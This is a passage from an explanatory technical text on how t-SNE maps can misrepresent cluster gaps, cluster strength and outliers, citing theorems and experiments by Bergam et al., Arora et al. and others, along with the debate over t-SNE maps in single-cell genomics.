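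The gaps between clusters on a t-SNE map are also unreliable. In one test with three clusters of 50 points each, one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 gave roughly the right gaps, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested gave the right gaps. An analyst who doesn't already know the gaps can't tell from the map which setting is right.

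A low perplexity can also produce clusters in data that has none. The 500 random points that spread out evenly at a perplexity of 30 formed clear clumps at a perplexity of 2. Even random points have nearest neighbours, and at a perplexity of 2 almost all of a point's affinity goes to a few of them. t-SNE pulls these small groups together, with little attraction between one group and another.

Sometimes two reasonable settings produce different shapes. In another example, two groups of 75 points shared a centre in 50 dimensions, but one group was 50 times as tight. At a perplexity of 30, the tight group lay inside the other, though it looked much too large. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group became a ring, which a viewer could mistake for a loop in the original data.

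### Adding a constant to every squared distance

An analyst can guard against some of these errors by changing the perplexity. But *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes a problem that comes from the formula for the affinities and occurs at every perplexity.

In the digits section, point A had neighbours B, C and D at squared distances of 1, 4 and 9. The table shows what happens if we add 100 to each squared distance and keep the bandwidth at 1.

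| Neighbour of A | Old squared distance | New squared distance | Old distance | New distance | Affinity, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 101 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.81 |
| C | 4 | 104 | 2 | 10.20 | 0.18 |
| D | 9 | 109 | 3 | 10.44 | 0.01 |

D used to be three times as far from A as B was. Now it is only 4% farther, yet B still gets 81% of the affinity and D about 1%. To see why, we can split the exponential for a neighbour at squared distance d², after adding a constant C:

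exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The factor exp(−C / 2σ²) is the same for every neighbour. With C = 100 and σ = 1, it is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². The factor appears in the numerator of each affinity and in every term of the denominator's sum, so it cancels.

This works for any bandwidth, so each bandwidth gives the same perplexity as before, and the search for the right one ends at the same value. The affinities in the data therefore stay the same, and so do the cost and gradient of every possible map. From the same starting positions, t-SNE draws exactly the same map.

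We can construct points with these new distances by giving each original point its own extra dimension and moving it √(C/2) along that dimension. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) in two extra dimensions, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. For C = 100, each point moves about 7.07.

### Strong clusters, weak clusters and one map

Adding a constant to all squared distances weakens the clusters, as measured by the silhouette score. Suppose all distances within clusters are 1 and all distances between clusters are 3. The score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. If we add 100 to the squared distances, the distances become √101 and √109, and the score falls to about 0.04. If we add 10,000, it falls to about 0.0004.

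Bergam and colleagues turn this into a theorem about stationary maps. These are maps where the gradient is zero for every point, so that the optimisation would stop there. They include the map with the lowest cost as well as the local solutions that t-SNE finds in practice. Take any dataset X with given clusters, and let ε be any number above 0 and up to 1. Then there is a dataset X_ε for which

silhouette(X_ε) = ε × silhouette(X)

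stationary maps of X_ε = stationary maps of X, at every perplexity

A dataset with arbitrarily weak clusters can share all its stationary maps with a well-clustered one, so even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 doesn't show how strong the clusters in the data are.

A companion theorem covers the opposite case, in which almost identical data give different maps. Let Y and Y′ be any two maps that t-SNE can produce for the same number of points at a given perplexity. For every ε above 0, there are datasets X and X′ such that

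1 − ε ≤ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / ‖x′ᵢ − x′ⱼ‖² ≤ 1 + ε for every pair of points

while Y is a stationary map of X and Y′ is a stationary map of X′. The proof starts with any dataset that gives Y. Adding a huge constant to its squared distances and then shrinking the whole dataset makes every distance nearly 1, and neither step changes the map. With 10,000 as the constant, squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 become 1.0001, 1.0004 and 1.0009. We can do the same to a dataset that gives Y′. Both datasets are now almost the same set of equidistant points, but they still have their original maps.

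The researchers started with 200 equidistant points, changed the distances by at most about 1% in different ways, and got very different t-SNE maps. In the lecture slides *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma asks students which of two similar maps shows three kinds of MNIST digit and which shows slightly disturbed equidistant points. A table of the distances in the data immediately shows which is which.

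The same method works on a standard biological dataset of 2,638 cells, each described by 50 numbers. Bergam and colleagues built an "impostor" dataset by scaling down the squared distances between the cells, adding 1 to each, and computing coordinates that fit the new distances. The impostor's t-SNE map is essentially indistinguishable from that of the real cells, although the clusters in the impostor data are far weaker.

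Weakly clustered data still has clusters, though. As Bergam and colleagues stress, adding a constant doesn't change the order of a point's neighbours. A classifier that labels each cell by its nearest neighbour would therefore do equally well on the impostor. So the map correctly shows which cells are most alike, but not how much more alike they are than other cells.

t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can be useful because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds roughly the same amount to each one. When Bergam and colleagues generated two clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the dimension grew, but the maps hardly changed. With real noise the cancellation is only approximate, because the added amount varies from pair to pair. That variation could keep t-SNE from separating the striped pictures even though a linear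 classifier could find them.

If an analyst first reduces the data with PCA, the cancellation is no longer exact. But in tests on 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar maps and very different silhouette scores.

### A single point in the middle

Bergam and colleagues also drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters. When they added one more point at the average of the 400, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot still showed them.

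In so many dimensions, nearly every point is closer to the average of all the points than to any other point. If each coordinate has a variance of 1 within a cluster, the squared distance between two points in the same cluster is about 4,000, but the squared distance from a point to its cluster's centre is only about 2,000. If the clusters are close together, the average of all the points is only slightly farther from the point than that centre is.

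The new point therefore gets a large share of every other point's affinity. Suppose a point has this one close neighbour and 399 others that are all equally far away. At a perplexity of 30, the close neighbour gets about 55% of the affinity and each of the others about 0.1%. The affinities then barely distinguish a point's own cluster from the other one, and t-SNE mainly optimizes for keeping all the points near the new one. A lower perplexity makes this worse, and at a perplexity of 1 all the affinity goes to the nearest neighbour.

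Someone has to choose this point deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real dataset contains such a point. Another experiment tried the attack on 2,225 BBC news articles about five topics, using 1,024 activations from a language model for each article. Adding 220 points designed to link different topics, about 10% of the original number, halved the map's silhouette score.

### How far away an outlier can appear

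In contrast, adding 1,100 extreme outliers to the news articles did not damage the clusters. t-SNE drew the outliers as part of the existing structure. This is convenient if they are errors that the analyst wants to ignore, but it hides them from an analyst who is looking for them.

To measure how extreme an outlier is, Bergam and colleagues find the widest empty strip that separates it from all the other points. They divide the strip's width by the largest distance between any two of the other points (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). This ratio can be arbitrarily large in the data, but on a stationary t-SNE map with many points it can't exceed about 3.266, whatever the data. For example, if the other points on such a map are at most 10 apart, the strip can be at most about 33 wide.

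The limit follows from how t-SNE chooses bandwidths. A point a million units from everything else gets a huge bandwidth, and its conditional affinities sum to 1, like any other point's. On the map, a point's affinities shrink as it moves away from the rest. If it were too far out, attraction would exceed repulsion and pull it back, so the map wouldn't be stationary. In practice, t-SNE placed outliers well within the limit. The number seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points.

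One test used 5,050 records of financial transactions, each with 30 numbers, and 50 of the records were fraudulent. All 50 were outliers in the original data by the strip measure. PCA kept most of them apart from the ordinary records, but t-SNE mixed them in. An investigator who looked for isolated points on the t-SNE map would have missed the frauds.

### When t-SNE does recover clusters

None of this contradicts the many cases where t-SNE finds real clusters. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that it succeeds when the clusters are round and well separated. Each cluster has a typical squared distance b, and a constant γ controls how strict the conditions are:

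- Within a cluster, every squared distance is at least b/(1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
- Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger b, where n is the number of points.

No cluster can be much smaller than average, either. With γ = 0.1, 10,000 points and b = 100, squared distances must be at least 91 within a cluster and at least 192 between clusters. When these conditions hold, t-SNE very probably places any two points in the same cluster at most half as far from each other as either is from any point outside the cluster.

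Because γ can be small, points in different clusters may be only slightly farther apart than points in the same cluster, provided that distances within each cluster vary even less. The guarantee can therefore apply to clusters with a low silhouette score, which is consistent with the impostor result.

For round bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, a distance of about d^(1/4) between centres is enough for t-SNE to separate them, ignoring constants and logarithms. In 10,000 dimensions that distance is 10, while a typical point is 100 from its own centre. Arora and colleagues show an example with ten clusters that t-SNE separates and PCA merges into one cloud. The striped and plain pictures in the Atari section were 5 apart in 1,000 dimensions, where d^(1/4) is about 5.6, so they fall slightly short even before accounting for the constants and logarithms.

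Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, had already proved that clusters contract during early exaggeration. They state their conditions for the affinities instead of the distances. Any two points in the same cluster must have an affinity of at least

1 / (10 × n × number of points in the cluster)

The map must also start in a tiny square around the centre, and for each point

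1/100 ≤ exaggeration × step size × (sum of its affinities within its cluster) ≤ 9/10

Each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast, down to a size that depends on how much affinity its points have with other clusters. According to Linderman and Steinerberger, the usual exaggeration of 12 and step size of 200 meet the conditions for up to about 20,000 points. Above that, the clusters still contract, but more slowly. The proof doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking to the same place, although the researchers consider this extremely unlikely with a random start.

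They also observed that t-SNE with strong exaggeration behaves like spectral clustering, an older method that groups points using the main directions of a table of their affinities. In 2022, Cai and Ma proved this for large datasets. All these results apply most clearly when the exaggeration grows with the number of points, but it is usually fixed at 12.

The theorems guarantee that the map will show the data's clusters if those clusters are of the right kind. An analyst can't use them to infer the data's structure from the map without an independent reason to believe that the data meet the conditions. A map without clusters is also inconclusive. Bergam and colleagues cite 2021 work by Yang and colleagues, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets did not meet Arora and colleagues' conditions.

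### A good map need not have the lowest cost

The guarantees describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, but t-SNE then minimises its ordinary objective. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, the map with the lowest value of that objective is the tiny one that Li and Mossel described.

To compare this with the positive results, they removed a band around the sphere's equator, leaving two separate caps. Their theorem still predicts that the globally optimal map is tiny. But Arora and colleagues' result implies that t-SNE should separate the caps, because they are far enough apart. Li and Mossel suggest several ways both could be true. The map might be tiny but show two clusters when enlarged. It might look good after early exaggeration and get worse afterwards. Or t-SNE might stop at a local optimum that is more useful than the global one.

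Their experiments mainly support the first explanation. With 1,000 points on a split sphere in 20 dimensions, the finished map correctly showed the two caps as separate clusters. But the arrangement within each cluster was nearly meaningless, because neighbours on the map were often not neighbours in the data.

The experiments used a perplexity of 30, not the fixed bandwidth that the theorem assumes. When all distances are nearly equal, a low perplexity makes t-SNE use small bandwidths, which magnify the remaining differences. This counteracts the collapse, and Li and Mossel needed 100,000 dimensions to see the finished map clearly shrink. Ordinary maps are therefore unlikely to collapse as the theorem describes, but they may magnify differences due purely to chance.

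### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biologists have argued about these problems more than anyone else. They often measure the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells, then use t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. Chari and Pachter (2023) argue in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that such maps do more harm than good, even for exploration.

They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data, using the Jaccard distance:

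1 − (number of neighbours in both lists) / (number of neighbours in at least one list)

The average distance was consistently above 0.7. Two lists of 30 that share 14 cells contain 46 different cells in total, so the distance between them is 1 − 14/46, or about 0.70. So typically fewer than half of the neighbours were the same. The maps also did badly at preserving which cell types were closest to which others, with correlations of 0.4 or less.

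To show how arbitrary the maps are, Chari and Pachter wrote Picasso, a program that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. In their measurements, the elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP plots did, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these two results but object that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE doesn't try to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and clusters for the same three datasets:

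| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a cell's 10 neighbours on the map that are also among its 10 neighbours in the data | 15–40% | under 5% |
| How often neighbours on the map have the same cell type | over 90% | under 62% |

t-SNE and UMAP also had silhouette scores more than 0.3 higher than the other two. The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which might have favoured some methods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

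This answers the elephant argument. A t-SNE map contains information about cell types that the elephant lacks and that Chari and Pachter's two measures could not detect. Their result on neighbours still holds, and Lause and colleagues' figures are consistent with it. Most of a cell's exact neighbours change, but the new ones are usually cells of the same type.

The silhouette scores are weaker evidence for the maps. Lause and colleagues found much higher scores on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the gene data, and they suggest that distances in the gene data are too noisy to be worth preserving. That may be right for these cells, but t-SNE also produces higher scores when it exaggerates weak clusters, a problem that the agreement between neighbours' cell types doesn't have.

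The two groups also got different results when predicting a cell's type from its neighbours. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from the map were consistently worse than predictions from higher-dimensional data. Lause and colleagues found them about as good or better, but they used different datasets and 10 neighbours instead of 50, so the results don't directly conflict.

The two groups' practical advice is more similar than their papers' titles suggest. Both say that distances on the map are distorted and that nobody should use its coordinates for further calculations. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, which an analyst must then test in the original data. Chari and Pachter would rather start with an analysis aimed at a specific question, because analysts can keep adjusting a map until it shows what they expected.

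### Checks on a map

Counting how many of each point's nearest neighbours a map preserves is a simple way to check it, but a low count can be misleading. In a dataset with thousands of similar cells, a cell's ten nearest neighbours are almost interchangeable with many others, so a map can lose most of them and still be useful. If labels are available, the share of neighbours with the same label is more informative.

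Running t-SNE several times with different perplexities and random starts shows which features of the map depend on those choices. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson tested this on points along a knotted loop. At a perplexity of 2, two of five runs gave a circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs looked the same apart from rotation or reflection.

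But neither check can reveal an impostor, because adding a constant preserves the order of neighbours and gives the same maps at every perplexity and from every start. To judge how strong the clusters are, the analyst has to look at the distances in the original data, for example by computing the silhouette score from them or displaying them in a table.

Clustering the original data also helps, but its agreement with the map isn't always independent confirmation. Chari and Pachter point out that common software for single-cell data gives the same table of nearest neighbours to both the clustering program and the mapping program. If the table is misleading, both results will be wrong in the same way. Linderman and Steinerberger raise a similar concern about using spectral clustering to confirm a t-SNE map.

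A PCA plot of the same data can show outliers and large-scale structure that t-SNE hides, as it did with the frauds and the added central point. But it can also merge clusters that t-SNE separates. If a pattern appears in only one of the two plots, the analyst should find out why before relying on it.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, developed scores that flag individual points on a map. They imagine adding one new point to the data, with the old points fixed on the map, and ask where t-SNE would place it. In a test with two overlapping clusters, they moved the new point from one centre to the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. Points that lie between the clusters in the data therefore appear clearly inside one of them on the map, which makes the division look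 sharper than it is.

Their perturbation score measures how far a point on the map moves after a moderate change to its data. A high score suggests that the point could almost as easily have landed somewhere else. The singularity score is for very small changes, and it depends on how sharply the cost curves around the point's position. Suppose the cost along one direction of the map is

cost = λy²/2 − xy

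where y is the position, x is a feature of the data and λ is the curvature. The lowest cost is at y = x/λ. If x changes by 0.1, y moves by 0.05 when λ is 2, but by 10 when λ is 0.01. The singularity score is 1/λ for the direction with the smallest curvature. When the perplexity is too low, points with high scores appear all over the map. Liu and colleagues recommend raising the perplexity until the highest scores stop falling quickly, and not much further.

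For 421 mouse embryonic stem cells, this led to a perplexity of 25. Liu and colleagues' measure of neighbourhood preservation was 0.56 at that perplexity, compared with 0.50 at the perplexity of 3 obtained with a rival method, scDEED. On another dataset, scDEED and a third method both gave a perplexity of 145, which preserved neighbourhoods slightly better than Liu and colleagues' choice of 95 (0.42 against 0.41).

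They tested the perturbation score on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, mapping its activations for ordinary test photographs and for pictures of textures, which belong to none of its classes. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In these clusters, a texture had a higher perturbation score than a genuine member about 75% of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but an analyst who relied on the score would still miss many misplaced points.

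Both scores assume that changing one point barely affects the rest of the map. When Liu and colleagues deleted single points from datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 points, the map typically changed by 3–7%. But the assumption can fail badly, as it does with Bergam and colleagues' central data point. An analyst can test the assumption by deleting the points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others and running t-SNE again.
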